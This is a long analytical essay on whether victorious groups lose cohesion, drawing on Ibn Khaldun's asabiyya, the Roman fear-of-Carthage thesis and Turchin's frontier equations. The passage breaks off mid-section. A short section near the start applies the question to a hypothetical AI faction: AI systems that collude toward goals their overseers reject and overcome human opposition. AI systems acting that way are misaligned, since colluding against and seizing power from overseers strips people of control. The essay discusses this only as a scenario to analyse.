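# Do victorious groups lose their cohesion? Asabiyya, the fear of enemies, and an AI faction without rivals

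## Two old claims about groups that win

Asabiyya is an Arabic word for the bond that makes people willing to defend and die for one another. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) built his theory of politics around it. He argued that groups with strong asabiyya conquer, then lose it within a few generations of ruling. Some fourteen centuries before him, Roman and Greek writers made a related claim about Rome. They held that fear of Carthage had kept the Romans at peace with each other, and that the Romans turned on one another after they destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. The Latin term for this fear is *metus hostilis*, "fear of the enemy".

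Ibn Khaldun and the Roman writers both considered whether a group that has beaten every opponent stays united. Without looking at history, one could argue either way. The winners have shown that they can act together and now have plenty to share, but they also have plenty to quarrel over and have lost the most obvious reason for putting up with one another. Both old answers are pessimistic for different reasons, and the difference matters when applying them to a new kind of group, such as AI systems that had overcome all human opposition.

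### Ibn Khaldun

Ibn Khaldun grew up in Tunis, in a family of scholars and officials that had left Seville at the time of the Christian conquest. According to Stone's *Ibn Khaldun and the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2006), the Black Death killed his parents and several of his teachers while he was in his teens, and he then moved from court to court as unstable dynasties lost power. The ruler of Fez jailed him in 1357 on suspicion of treason, according to Leezenberg's *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima, 1377* (2024), and in 1366 he fled Bougie, a port in present-day Algeria, after surrendering it to rebels who had killed its king. From 1375 to 1379 he withdrew to a remote castle, where he wrote the *Muqaddimah* ("Introduction"). In 1382 he moved to Egypt, where he served as a judge; by Stone's count he gained and lost official appointments six times before his death.

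The *Muqaddimah* opens a long chronicle, most of it about North African dynasties. Ibn Khaldun wanted to find the regular process behind the rise and fall of rulers that other chroniclers reported. He described societies as he found them, whereas earlier Islamic philosophers had described ideal ones. He borrowed Aristotle's scheme of causes, and on Leezenberg's reading the efficient cause, which sets a civilisation going, is asabiyya, or "group feeling" in Franz Rosenthal's translation, the only complete one in English. The book is less rigorous than Ibn Khaldun intended. Leezenberg reports Aziz al-Azmeh's argument that several of its central terms keep their loose everyday meanings and that Ibn Khaldun wavers over which cause is which. Ottoman officials of the seventeenth century still turned to the book to explain why their own empire was stagnating and how they might postpone the worst.

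### Rome and Carthage

Rome fought three wars with Carthage, a trading power on the coast of what is now Tunisia. The first (264–241 BC) was mainly over Sicily. In the second (218–201 BC), the Carthaginian general Hannibal crossed the Alps and campaigned in Italy for fourteen years, and Rome came close to losing. The peace of 201 BC stripped Carthage of its overseas territories, imposed a heavy indemnity and barred it from waging war without Rome's consent. When Carthage nevertheless fought a neighbour that was raiding its land, Rome declared war a third time, in 149 BC. Three years later Roman troops stormed the city, killed or enslaved its people and demolished it.

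Thirteen years after that, in 133 BC, a crowd of senators and their attendants beat to death Tiberius Gracchus, an elected tribune who had pushed through a redistribution of public land. More political killings followed. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched his legions on Rome, and the civil wars that Julius Caesar began in 49 BC ended the republic. The historian Sallust, who had served under Caesar, later placed the turning point at the fall of Carthage.

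Carthage had not been a serious military danger to Rome since 201 BC. If fear of it held the Romans together until 146 BC, the fear outlasted the danger by more than half a century. That is possible, since people can go on fearing a weakened enemy, but it means the Roman argument has to be about what citizens believed rather than Carthage's actual military strength.

### What it means for a group to be cohesive

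Cohesion is the willingness of a group's members to make sacrifices for the group and to refrain from acting against one another. This definition is close to what Ibn Khaldun meant by group feeling, which in Rosenthal's translation is "affection and willingness to fight and die for each other", but it leaves out affection. People may stand by a group for other reasons, so the definition doesn't assume that affection is necessary.

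Whether the winners stayed united depends on which group is meant, because a smaller group can be cohesive at the expense of a larger one. Sulla's soldiers stuck together when they marched on Rome, while the citizen body they belonged to was losing its cohesion. Ibn Khaldun saw the same thing in tribes. A tribe contains several leading families, each with its own group feeling, and it splits unless one group feeling is strong enough to absorb the rest.

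Coordination, or acting in step, is one of the things easily mistaken for cohesion. A large Roman warship had about 280 oarsmen, who needed long and tiring practice to row as a unit. Even a crew that rowed perfectly might have scattered at the first chance of escape. Cohesion doesn't guarantee coordination either, since cousins who would die for each other may fight as a disorderly mob.

Obedience also looks like cohesion from the outside, and it can last for centuries after the cohesion is gone. Ibn Khaldun distinguished the two. A tribal chief's followers obey him although he cannot force them to. A king can force his subjects, and once his family has ruled for long enough, people obey out of habit, as if submission were an article of faith. The dynasty can then last a long time without group feeling. Ibn Khaldun's example is the Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad, who by his account had lost the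 Arab group feeling behind them by the middle of the ninth century. They kept the title for another four hundred years, supported and for much of the time controlled by Persian and Turkish clients, until the Mongols killed the caliph in 1258.

Strength is the ability to win. Ibn Khaldun says that at the battle of al-Qadisiyya some 30,000 Muslims routed 120,000 Persians. Such figures in medieval histories deserve little trust, but his explanation does not depend on them. He says the larger army lost despite its size because it lacked cohesion, and its soldiers wanted different things, feared death and abandoned one another. Strength and cohesion are harder to tell apart after a complete victory, because no opponent is left to test the group. It could lose most of its cohesion and remain just as dominant.

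### Three changes that come with victory

When a group wins outright, at least three things change, usually at about the same time.

Time passes. The people who fought grow old, and others who only heard about the struggle take their places.

The winners grow rich from taxes, land, plunder and offices, and their lives become easier than they were when they learned to rely on each other.

The group's members stop perceiving an external threat, meaning a danger from outside that they believe would harm the whole group. An enemy they don't know about can't hold them together, and one who threatens only some of them, or offers the others a separate peace, may well divide them.

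Ibn Khaldun blames the loss of group feeling on wealth and on the business of ruling that brings it in. He counts in generations, but his examples show that he does not think age alone weakens a group. The relatives of a ruling house who stay out of government, and so out of luxury, keep their group feeling over the same years in which the rulers lose theirs. He also says that the Israelites' forty years in the desert gave a cowed generation time to die off and a fierce one time to grow up, so their group feeling grew over those years. He does not blame the lack of an enemy either. His dynasties always face an outside or subject group that is able and willing to replace them, and that does so when they weaken, so in his account an enemy is not enough to keep rulers united.

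Roman writers blame the loss of a feared enemy, though less consistently than their reputation suggests. *Metus Hostilis* (Rehman 2021), an essay on what Sallust might teach a United States facing China, quotes two of his works on the fall of Carthage. In the *War with Jugurtha*, Sallust writes that fear of the enemy had preserved good morals and that its removal let in arrogance. In *Catiline's War*, he writes that men who had borne hardship easily found leisure and wealth a burden. Rome lost its enemy and received the plunder of Carthage and Corinth in the same year, so we cannot decide between these two causes from the Roman case alone.

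Ibn Khaldun's account also mixes two causes, comfort and safety, which appear together in most of his examples. His townspeople go soft partly because they are rich, but also because walls and hired soldiers keep them safe. His desert people carry weapons and nap lightly because nobody else will defend them.

To pull them apart one needs groups in which they come separately. A rich group that still faces a dangerous enemy would be one kind of case, and a poor group at peace would be the other. Suppose that an observer could follow both for several generations:

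| Case | If wealth does the damage | If the missing enemy does | If age alone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, still under threat | Comes apart | Holds together | Comes apart |
| Poor, at peace | Holds together | Comes apart | Comes apart |

Neither Ibn Khaldun nor the Romans defended the explanation in the last column, but it is needed because any group observed fifty years after a victory is also fifty years older. Some groups may lose cohesion as they age, whatever happens to them.

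How quickly a group loses cohesion also helps tell the two explanations apart. Relief from fear could set people quarrelling almost at once, but Ibn Khaldun's process needs children who have grown up in comfort, and he says one generation takes at least forty years to replace another. Gracchus was murdered only thirteen years after the end of Carthage in 146 BC, too soon for children raised in luxury from that year to have replaced their parents' generation. But if the luxury began with the spoils of earlier wars, there could have been enough time, so the timing helps only if we know when the money started to arrive.

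History rarely supplies clean cases for the table. Rich groups attract attackers, but they can also pay to keep them away. Survivorship bias is a worse problem. Threatened groups that are divided tend to be conquered and are then missing from the comparison, so the ones that remain would look unusually united even if threat had done nothing to unite them.

### Why ask this about AI systems

An AI faction is several AI systems acting together toward goals that their human overseers do not accept. The members might be copies of one model or different models from different developers. No such faction has ever taken power, but some people fear one could, and what followed would depend a good deal on whether it stayed united. If winning groups tend to split, a single AI power might not last; otherwise, it might last indefinitely. A split would not necessarily help anyone else, just as Rome's civil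 wars did not help the Carthaginians.

For an AI faction, it matters which change at victory causes the decay. If groups decay because heirs raised in comfort replace founders who were not, a faction of AI models could avoid the process entirely, since models do not have to age or be replaced. But if the cause is the loss of a common enemy, the faction would face the problem as soon as it won, even with all its original members.

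Copies of one model will probably act alike in similar circumstances because they are the same program, and an observer could mistake this for solidarity. But it counts only as coordination, rather than cohesion, unless there is some reason to think that a copy would accept a loss for the sake of the others, or would refrain from harming them when it stood to gain by it.

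## How ruling destroys the group feeling that won power

Ibn Khaldun begins with Bedouin camps, which have no state to protect them. Elders keep order through the respect they command, and young men do the fighting. He thinks the fighters succeed only if they are a close-knit group of common descent, because a man with no kin in the ranks expects nobody to stand by him and slips away when danger comes (*The Muqaddimah*, abridged English edition, chapter II, section 7).

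### What group feeling is made of

The bond works through shame. In II.8 Ibn Khaldun writes that people feel ashamed when someone wrongs a relative and want to step in. But he calls a pedigree "something imaginary and devoid of reality", useful only so far as it brings people into close contact, and says that an ancestor known only from remote history moves hardly anyone. In III.18 he lists what creates the attachment: long familiarity, growing up together, having had the same wet nurse, and sharing the circumstances of life and death. Relatives usually have these things in common, so group feeling usually follows descent.

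Outsiders can therefore acquire group feeling. A man who flees his own tribe after committing a crime may join another, whose members will treat him as one of their own in matters of revenge and blood money. In time people forget that he came from elsewhere. Clients and slaves likewise take on the group feeling of the family they serve and lose that of the family they were born into. Ibn Khaldun's example in II.13 is the Barmecides, a Persian family said to have kept fire temples, who rose to greatness as clients of the Abbasid caliphs and owed none of their standing in Baghdad to their Persian ancestors. Clients and slaves still rank below their masters, however, and in II.11 he denies that a newcomer can ever lead the tribe, because its members knew he was a newcomer when the leadership was settled on someone else's line.

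Clients' attachment to a family also depends on when they joined it. Those who joined before the family had power lived with it on nearly equal terms, and later observers often take them for relatives. Once the family rules, rank separates it from its followers. It can still recruit, but the new clients are little better than strangers and will be less attached to it than the old ones were.

In III.10 Ibn Khaldun argues that the separate bonds of a tribe's leading families combine only when one of them dominates, borrowing from the physics of his day, in which elements in equal proportions could not mix. The group feeling of a conquering tribe is thus unequal from the start, with one family at the top. That family can absorb people outside the tribe. If it meets an equal, each side keeps its own territory. If it wins, it adds the losers' strength to its own and aims higher, until it is a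 match for the ruling dynasty. It then replaces a dynasty that is already weak or enters the service of one that is still strong, as the Turks did under the Abbasids.

Religion can add to this power. Ibn Khaldun thought Bedouins were the people least willing to take orders from each other, and that hardly one of them would give up the leadership even to his father. A shared faith removes this jealousy and gives them a single aim. But it cannot do so without a tribe to build on. Early in the fourteenth century, a preacher called al-Abbas led some of the Ghumara, a people of northern Morocco, into the town of Badis, and died forty days after his mission began. Ibn Khaldun tells the story in III.6 as a warning to reformers who have no group feeling behind them. Religious unity can also fade. While it lasts, a tribe may rule others with stronger group feeling, but once it goes, those others can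 overpower their rulers. A group could lose power this way even if none of its members had grown rich.

Modern readers translate asabiyya in different ways. Leezenberg calls it "tribal solidarity". The Schumacher Center for a New Economics, introducing a selection from the book, offers "solidarity", "group feeling" and "group consciousness". It says that Ibn Khaldun widened an older meaning, attachment to one's tribe, to include people with long and close cultural ties to a group. Ibn Khaldun Today's *Sociology as Exposed by Ibn Khaldun* (2024) links the word more closely to organised power, describing asabiyya as the "vitality" of a state or dynasty, which rests on the influence of a tribe or family.

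There is some support for each of these readings. When Ibn Khaldun writes about shame and shared childhoods, he clearly means an attachment, which most often comes from kinship. But in III.8 he makes group feeling depend on the number of supporters, and in III.45 he says that it shows itself in soldiers, which sounds more like power. The choice affects how much he is claiming. If asabiyya is power, then saying that a dynasty falls when it loses its asabiyya only means that it falls when it becomes weak, which nobody would dispute. If asabiyya is an attachment, he could be wrong, because the members of some dynasties might have stayed devoted to each other and lost anyway. The attachment reading is more useful. It is also probably more faithful, because in II.18 he writes that group feeling produces the ability to defend oneself, so he treats that ability as a result of group feeling.

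### The ruler stops sharing

In III.10 and III.11, Ibn Khaldun gives three reasons why ruling destroys the group feeling that made it possible: the ruler's treatment of his own people, the cost of luxury, and the effect of an easy life on character.

Before the victory, a Bedouin chief needs his kinsmen for defence, so he has to rule them kindly or lose them. At the start of a dynasty, the ruler still depends on his tribe. In III.39 Ibn Khaldun says that the early revenues go to the ruler's fellow tribesmen according to their usefulness, and that the ruler takes so little for himself that his ministers and secretaries are often destitute. The ruler accepts this because he hopes to control the tribesmen later.

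Once a ruler controls the other families in his group, he cuts their share of the glory. Ibn Khaldun gives two reasons why one man ends up with all of it. Pride, he believes, is innate, and government needs a single head because several people with equal authority would disagree and might ruin everything. The change may come under the first ruler, or under the second or third if the other families resist hard enough, but he thinks no dynasty avoids it.

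The kinship that made a ruler's relatives valuable to him also makes them dangerous, because they have as good a claim to the throne as he does. He therefore gives the great offices (chief minister, general, tax collector) to outsiders who depend on him alone. Ibn Khaldun writes in III.17 that the ruler's own people then become his enemies, hate him and wait for his luck to turn. Some rulers go further and kill their relatives. By Ibn Khaldun's account, the Abbasids killed or exiled the descendants of Abu Talib, who were their own kinsmen, and so broke up the wider clan's group feeling. They had used Arab commanders and governors for a while, but the office of chief minister later went to the Barmecides and other non-Arabs, and the dynasty came to belong to people who had not founded it.

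The tribesmen who survive this treatment lose interest in fighting. When they all shared in the glory, they would rather have died than give it up, but now they have no share to defend. Their children grow up seeing the army as a job and their allowances as wages, and Ibn Khaldun remarks that a person would rarely hire himself out to be killed.

Rulers gradually restrict who can see them. A new ruler from the desert is easy to approach. The Umayyad caliphs began to keep the common people out, and the Abbasids admitted only a few intimates. In later dynasties, ministers also cut a young ruler off from his father's friends in order to control him. Ibn Khaldun treats this last restriction as a sign that a dynasty is near its end (III.42).

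This part of the argument requires only that the leader no longer depend on the people who put him in power, so the same thing could in principle happen to a group of people or machines that never becomes rich or soft. It may resemble the Roman theory, since a ruler with no enemies needs fewer fighters, but Ibn Khaldun's ruler can dispense with his kinsmen while the enemy is still there. Taxes let him pay other men to fight, and his kinsmen may worry him more than any foreigner does. On this account, a new external threat would not necessarily restore the old bond, because the ruler might respond by hiring more strangers.

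### Luxury and the shrinking army

Luxury strengthens a dynasty at first, because prosperous people have more children and a rich house attracts more clients. In III.14 Ibn Khaldun counts about 150,000 Arabs in the time of the Prophet and the early caliphs, and he accepts a report that the caliph al-Mutasim later besieged the city of Amorium with 900,000 men. The second figure is surely far too high, but his general point is reasonable, and it means a dynasty's wealth and strength rise together for a generation or two.

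According to Ibn Khaldun, trouble starts when people's habits lead them to spend more than they earn. Soldiers can no longer live on what the ruler gives them, so he raises their allowances. If his revenue stays the same, he can then afford fewer soldiers. As tastes grow more expensive, he has to raise allowances and shrink the army again, then a third and a fourth time, until the army is as small as it can be and neighbours or subject tribes feel bold enough to attack.

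He gives no figures, so suppose that a dynasty collects 1,000,000 coins a year, spends all of it on the army and pays each soldier 100, so it has 10,000 soldiers. It then raises their pay by 25 per cent three times. In general, if pay rises by a fraction *g* each time and revenue stays fixed, the number of soldiers after *n* rises is the original number divided by (1 + *g*)ⁿ.

| | Pay per soldier | Soldiers if revenue stays at 1,000,000 | Soldiers if revenue also falls by a tenth each time |
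|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one rise | 125 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| After two rises | 156.25 | 6,400 | 5,184 |
| After three rises | 195.31 | 5,120 | 3,732 |

Even with fixed revenue, the dynasty loses nearly half its army. Ibn Khaldun assumes fixed revenue in III.11 for simplicity. The last column is closer to what he believed, although the rate of a tenth is invented. In III.36 he argues that a young dynasty raises a lot of money from light taxes, because people who keep most of their earnings have a reason to work, and that revenue falls as the dynasty ages and taxes become heavy, because its subjects give up.

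Rulers' remedies tend to make matters worse. They put duties on goods in the markets and at the city gates. Some go into business themselves, and Ibn Khaldun explains in III.38 why this is a mistake. A ruler can force farmers to sell to him cheaply and merchants to buy from him at a high price, but he makes only a small profit and ruins the people whose taxes he lives on. Other rulers torture their tax collectors to find out what they have stolen, or seize the fortunes that officials made under earlier rulers. Officials expect this and try to leave with their money, but they usually fail.

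None of this has to happen if revenue rises as fast as pay. A ruler whose income also rose by a quarter each time would keep all 10,000 soldiers. The argument therefore works only if something limits income. Ibn Khaldun gives such a limit in III.7, where he says that a conquering group stops expanding once it has used up its people in frontier garrisons. After that, the dynasty has no new provinces to tax and has to get any extra money from its existing subjects.

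The calculation shows that the army gets smaller, but he also doesn't discuss whether it becomes less loyal. A small army may be as loyal as a large one, and higher pay might even make it more loyal. Luxury damages cohesion less directly, when the ruler can't pay for a war and takes the money from his own people. He may keep it or give it to his children and favourites. His people then resent him much as they did when he pushed them out of office.

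### What an easy life does to people

Ibn Khaldun writes in II.5 that a man is the child of his customs rather than of his natural disposition. In II.15 he compares settled tribesmen to gazelles and wild donkeys that lose their vigour, and even the look of their coats, once people have tamed and fed them. The founders of a dynasty could cross a desert and endure hunger, but their grandchildren can't. The grandchildren hardly differ from other townspeople except that they have kept their emblems and their skill with weapons, which he warns makes them look more dangerous than they are.

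Ibn Khaldun's best illustration comes from the early Arab armies, which took their families on campaign. The camels carrying the women and children stood in a line behind the fighting men, so horsemen who had charged and pulled back could rally in front of the people they most wanted to protect. Once the Arabs lived in palaces, they left their families at home and put baggage animals in the rear instead. The men had less reason to defend baggage, so the line broke more easily. Rulers in the Maghrib (north-west Africa) eventually hired European Christians, who were used to fighting in close order, to stand behind their own men. This example is more persuasive than his general remarks about softness because it identifies a specific reason for standing firm that disappeared when the army's way of life changed.

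Comfort is only part of the explanation, since people who live under a government also get used to being told what to do. In II.6, Ibn Khaldun says that laws enforced by punishment break a person's fortitude, and that even schooling, including religious study, has something of this effect. He says the companions of Muhammad obeyed the religious law without losing their courage because their restraint came from within.

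Ibn Khaldun's examples imply that subjection can destroy group feeling even without wealth. He holds that the Israelites lost theirs in Egypt, where they were far from rich, because the Egyptians had humiliated and oppressed them. A tribe that has to pay tribute shows the same meekness. But the ruler's relatives who stay out of government are also subject to him, and they keep their group feeling as long as they avoid luxury. Ibn Khaldun does not reconcile these cases. He may have thought that people can bear exclusion from power but not oppression, in which case the outcome would depend on how harshly the ruler treats his own side.

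### Four generations of a family, three of a dynasty

Ibn Khaldun counts generations in two schemes, which are easy to confuse because both describe heirs who are worse than their ancestors.

The scheme in II.14 is about the prestige of a single family, which Ibn Khaldun says lasts four generations at best. The man who builds the family's reputation knows what work it took. His son learns this from him directly, but understands it less well because he has not done the work himself. The grandson has only tradition to imitate. The great-grandson destroys what the others built. People have deferred to him all his life, so he assumes they do it because of his birth, and he treats them with contempt. He does not know that his ancestors earned obedience by being humble and considerate towards their followers.

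The followers then revolt and choose a leader from another branch of the same group, once they are satisfied that he has the qualities the old line has lost. Group feeling survives, and the members rely on it to remove a bad leader, so the tribe may be as cohesive as ever after the family falls. Ibn Khaldun applies the rule to kings, tribal chiefs and town families, and he allows that some families fall sooner and others last into a fifth or sixth generation.

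In III.12 he says that a dynasty usually lasts three generations of forty years each, and that the group's own bond wears out over that time. The first generation is hardy and shares its glory. The second gets used to plenty and to obeying one man, but its members knew the founders personally, and they keep some of the old virtues and hope the old days will return. The third has forgotten desert life. Its members have lost their group feeling and depend on the dynasty to defend them. The ruler has to bring in other men to fight for him, and the dynasty lasts until someone destroys it.

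The two schemes also give different causes of decline. The family declines because each heir understands less well than his father why people followed the family, while the dynasty declines through the combination of luxury and domination. Ibn Khaldun connects the schemes loosely by saying that the dynasty wears out in three generations and that its prestige is therefore gone by the fourth.

Ibn Khaldun's figure of 120 years has a weak foundation. He takes it from physicians and astrologers, who gave it as the natural span of a human life, and he supports the forty-year generation with the Israelites' forty years in the desert. He also calls forty years the average length of a life, a few lines after saying that Muslims live to between sixty and seventy. A note in the abridged edition points out that these statements don't agree. He did not get the number by counting dynasties, although other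 people have since counted them.

The Almohads, a Berber religious movement that took Marrakesh in 1147 and lost it in 1269, fit Ibn Khaldun's account well. He says that they were at first too austere to wear silk and gold, and that they abolished the screened enclosure in which rulers prayed apart. Their third ruler, al-Mansur, brought the enclosure back. After his death, according to Ibn Khaldun, the dynasty weakened and the Christians took most of Spain. The Abbasids fit badly, since they held the caliphate in Baghdad from the middle of the eighth century until 1258. In III.8, Ibn Khaldun argues that empires with many provinces last longer because they collapse from the edges inwards and each province takes time to fall away. This is plausible, but it means that a dynasty's lifespan depends on its size as well as on the ageing of its founders' descendants.

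In III.15 Ibn Khaldun also describes five stages that a dynasty usually passes through, based on how its rulers behave. The ruler first shares power with the people who won it, and then excludes them. In the third stage he collects taxes, puts up monuments and pays his troops well and on time. In the fourth a contented successor copies his predecessors, and in the fifth the last ruler squanders the money, promotes incompetent favourites and drives away the men who served his ancestors. On this account the ruler damages the group in the second stage, before the dynasty's most splendid years. An observer who judged by the buildings and parades would therefore think the rulers were strongest when they had already lost the support of their own kin.

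### The exceptions

In III.44 Ibn Khaldun calls this ageing natural and therefore incurable. He compares a late recovery to a lamp wick that flares up just before it goes out. But he also describes several dynasties that kept power after losing their group feeling, or that found a substitute for it.

Obedience can become a habit, as it did under the Abbasids, and then a dynasty hardly needs group feeling. In III.45 Ibn Khaldun adds that such a dynasty may be safer from rebels than ever. Nobody alive can remember a time before it, people hardly think of disobeying, and the public would oppose anyone who rebelled, so hired soldiers are enough to defend it. He still thinks the dynasty is wasting away, like a body that gets no food, but he doesn't say when it will end.

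How much group feeling a ruler needs also depends on the country. According to III.9, the first Muslim armies in North Africa had to keep defeating the Berbers, because whenever they destroyed one tribe another took its place. They had no such trouble in Iraq and Syria, where the people were a mixture of town and city dwellers and nobody was left to organise resistance once the Persian and Byzantine garrisons had lost. Ibn Khaldun found Egypt the most peaceful of kingdoms in his own time, with a sultan, his subjects and few tribes. A weak dynasty might therefore last for centuries in Egypt but only a few years in the Atlas mountains.

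Rulers can also recruit hardy people from outside their own group. The Mamluks, whom Ibn Khaldun calls the Turkish dynasty, were soldiers who had come to Egypt as slaves and took it over in 1250. Their sons grew up in comfort in the ruling class, and in III.11 he reports that the rulers preferred to fill the army with newly bought slaves, who fought more eagerly and endured more hardship. The Almohad branch in Ifriqiya, roughly modern Tunisia, likewise recruited Arabs and Zanata Berbers and passed over its own pampered people. By his account, this gave the dynasty a new life, unaffected by age. When he moved to Egypt in 1382, the Mamluks had outlasted the 120 years he gave as a dynasty's usual limit, and they ruled until 1517.

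This seems to conflict with III.17, where he says that a ruler who favours outsiders over his own people has caught a fatal disease. One could reconcile the two passages by separating toughness from attachment to the ruler. New soldiers bring the toughness that a soft dynasty lacks, but they do not bring back the goodwill of the relatives whom the ruler has pushed aside, and they are never as close to him as his early companions were. So recruitment would repair the harm done by easy living but not the harm done by excluding relatives. The Mamluks may have escaped the worst of both. Ibn Khaldun says that power passed among the Turkish rulers and their groups, from one branch to another, so the relatives of one sultan had less reason to feel that the state had been stolen from them.

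That reading goes a little beyond his text. But the text does show that decline is less automatic than his comparison with old age suggests, because a dynasty that keeps replacing its soldiers interrupts one of the processes the comparison depends on.

### Decay without a fall

Ibn Khaldun gives the most important exception in III.12. He writes that dynasties do not as a rule last longer than 120 years unless, by chance, "no one appears to attack them". An old dynasty that can no longer defend itself may survive only because no rival attacks it.

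He makes two predictions. The first is that a group that has won power will lose its cohesion, whether or not anybody opposes it. The second is that it will lose power, but only when a challenger with stronger group feeling comes to take it.

Muslim Spain shows that rulers without group feeling can stay in power until a strong rival appears. A branch of the Umayyads had ruled there since 756, after the Abbasids overthrew the rest of the family in the east. In III.2 Ibn Khaldun says that when their Arab group feeling was gone, small princes divided the country among themselves and took caliphs' titles. These princes had no group feeling either, but they were safe because Spain no longer had any tribes that could challenge them. They relied on clients and on Berber soldiers from across the strait until the Almoravids arrived from Africa with the strong group feeling of the Lamtuna tribe and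 removed them all.

Later versions of the theory tend to leave this out. Alatas (2020), in *The Contemporary Significance of Ibn Khaldun for Decolonial Sociology*, recounts how the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset retold it in 1934. In Ortega's telling, nomads conquer a city, catch the "virus of softness" and are then at the mercy of the next nomads, in a cycle of about 120 years. Alatas also quotes Friedrich Engels, who does not mention Ibn Khaldun but describes a similar cycle in which townsmen grow rich and lax, poor Bedouins unite under a prophet to punish and rob them, and a hundred years later the victors are in the same position. Both men assume that the next conquerors are always waiting in the desert. In North Africa they usually were, and Alatas notes that Ibn Khaldun drew mainly, though not only, on Arab and Berber dynasties. With attackers so close, decay and defeat would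 nearly always occur together and be easy to mistake for one process.

A dynasty without a challenger can still split, and Ibn Khaldun says in III.43 that this is the first visible result of a dynasty's old age. The ruler begins to kill relatives who might replace him. Others flee to distant provinces, where his authority is already weak, and set up their own rule. The Abbasids lost Spain to an Umayyad refugee and part of the Maghrib to another fugitive, Idris. Provincial governors may also stop obeying. They usually don't attack the capital, he explains in III.48, because they are satisfied with what they have. Such a governor takes part of the realm and leaves the ruler on his throne, so he doesn't replace the rulers as a challenger would, but the group that won power together is now divided.

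Officials can also take over from inside. When a child inherits the throne, a minister may govern for him, keep him amused in the palace and pass the real power on to his own sons. Ibn Khaldun explains in III.20 that such a minister doesn't claim the royal title because the ruler's family and tribe would resent it and turn on him, since he has no standing of his own to make people obey. The dynasty continues in name, so a list of its rulers would not show the change.

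Even a strong challenger usually has to wait, because most people, including many of its own followers, still feel that they owe the old dynasty obedience and are frightened by its wealth and display. Ibn Khaldun says in III.48 that new dynasties therefore win by persistence, after a long series of indecisive battles, when the old dynasty's weakness has become obvious. The Abbasids' supporters spent ten years or more in Khurasan, in eastern Iran, before they defeated the Umayyads. The date a dynasty falls is a poor guide to when its members stopped being willing to fight for each other, because it also depends on whether there was anyone to attack it and how long the attackers took to find out that they could win.

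## Do dynasties age? Models and data

Researchers have used two methods to test whether ruling groups wear out over time. Some model a group's solidarity with equations and compare the rise and fall of the simulated states with that of real ones. Others collect the start and end dates of hundreds of states and calculate whether an old state is more likely to end than a young one. The equations are harder to check than the dates, but only the equations include a cause of decline.

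### Turchin's frontier model

Peter Turchin, a population biologist who took up history, modelled asabiya with equations in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He argued that solidarity grows on what he calls metaethnic frontiers, where a group lives next to a very different people, with another religion or way of life, such as Russia's border with the steppe nomads. It shrinks in the interior, where neighbours are much alike.

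In the simplest version, a state is a strip of land that begins at the frontier and runs back into the interior. Cheon and Poghosyan, in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, reproduce its two equations:

d*A*/d*t* = *cSA*(1 − *A*/*h*) − *a*

d*S*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *A*/2*b*) *S*(1 − *S*)

- *A* is the state's territory (the length of the strip), and *S* is the average solidarity of its people, from 0 to 1.
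- *c* sets how fast solidarity turns into conquest, and *h* is the size at which distance stops all expansion.
- *a* is the land that pressure from neighbours takes away in each unit of time *t*.
- *r* is the rate at which solidarity grows on the border itself, and *b* is the width of the frontier zone.

Turchin assumes that solidarity grows fastest at the border, at rate *r*, that this growth slows steadily with distance, and that it turns into decline beyond the frontier zone, which has width *b*. Averaged over a state of depth *A*, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *A*/2*b*). Solidarity therefore grows on balance only if the state is less than twice as deep as its frontier zone. In a deeper state, losses in the interior outweigh gains near the border.

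If *c* = 1, *h* = 1, *a* = 0.03, *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.2, the threshold is a territory of 0.4. Cheon and Poghosyan also use these values in some of their examples.

| Territory | Solidarity | Change in solidarity | Change in territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.031 | +0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.031 | +0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.011 | −0.006 |

The state in the middle row is losing solidarity, but it gains land almost twice as fast as the small state because it expands from a larger base. At that size it starts to lose land only when solidarity drops below 0.125. Ibn Khaldun describes a ruler in much the same position, who builds monuments after turning his kinsmen against him.

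Decay isn't inevitable even in this model. Cheon and Poghosyan show that the outcome depends on whether the threshold 2*b* is smaller or larger than half of *h*. If it is smaller, as it is here, a state near the balance point swings further and further from it. If it is larger, a state can settle at a size of 2*b*. So a state that reaches the limit of its power before it has far outgrown its frontier may last.

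The Computational Model Library's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* describes the frontier theory as essentially a formalisation of Ibn Khaldun. That seems to overstate the resemblance, because the equations include no luxury, no generations and no ruler who pushes out his relatives. Solidarity falls as more of the people live far from a dangerous neighbour, which is closer to the Roman explanation. But the enemy remains in the model, since *a* stays constant, so a state can lose its solidarity while it still has enemies if most of its people live far from them.

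Cheon and Poghosyan add a third equation, for religion and culture, which can support a state after its original solidarity has gone. They changed only the starting territory, from 0.245 to 0.405, and the simulated state lasted indefinitely instead of rising and falling once. A modeller with that much freedom can imitate almost any imperial history, so resemblance to a real history is weak evidence for a model.

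### Why solidarity might need competition

In his frontier model, Turchin assumes that a hostile border produces solidarity, and he justifies this with a theory of selection between groups. Mesoudi's *Model 12*, a tutorial version of the theory, explains that people in a group high in asabiya fight for each other and contribute to things that benefit everyone. They also punish free riders, who enjoy the benefits without contributing. Competition favours groups with many contributors, even though free riders do better than contributors within any one group.

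Suppose each contributor gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which the whole group shares equally. Of two groups of 100 members, one has 80 contributors and the other has 20.

| | Contributors' average gain | Free riders' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 80 contributors | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Group with 20 contributors | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both groups, counted together | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| The same people merged into one group | 0.50 | 1.50 |

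Within each group, free riders earn more than contributors, but contributors earn slightly more on average across both groups, because most of them live in the successful group. If the successful group grows at the other's expense, contributing can spread. After the groups merge, everyone shares the same pot, so free riders gain 1 more than contributors, and people who copy their most successful neighbours will stop contributing.

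According to this argument, a group that absorbs its last competitor removes the pressure that made its members cooperate, whether or not they are rich. But the argument also assumes that free riding goes unpunished. In the example, a fine of more than 1 would eliminate the free riders' advantage with or without a rival group, as long as somebody was willing to collect it.

### Testing the models on the map

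Turchin tested his theory on Europe by comparing where the frontiers lay with where large states later grew. The maps he used are online in *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory*, in a sequence of 19 panels. The description of *Historical Dynamics* on his website presents the results as confirmation that solidarity produces expansive states.

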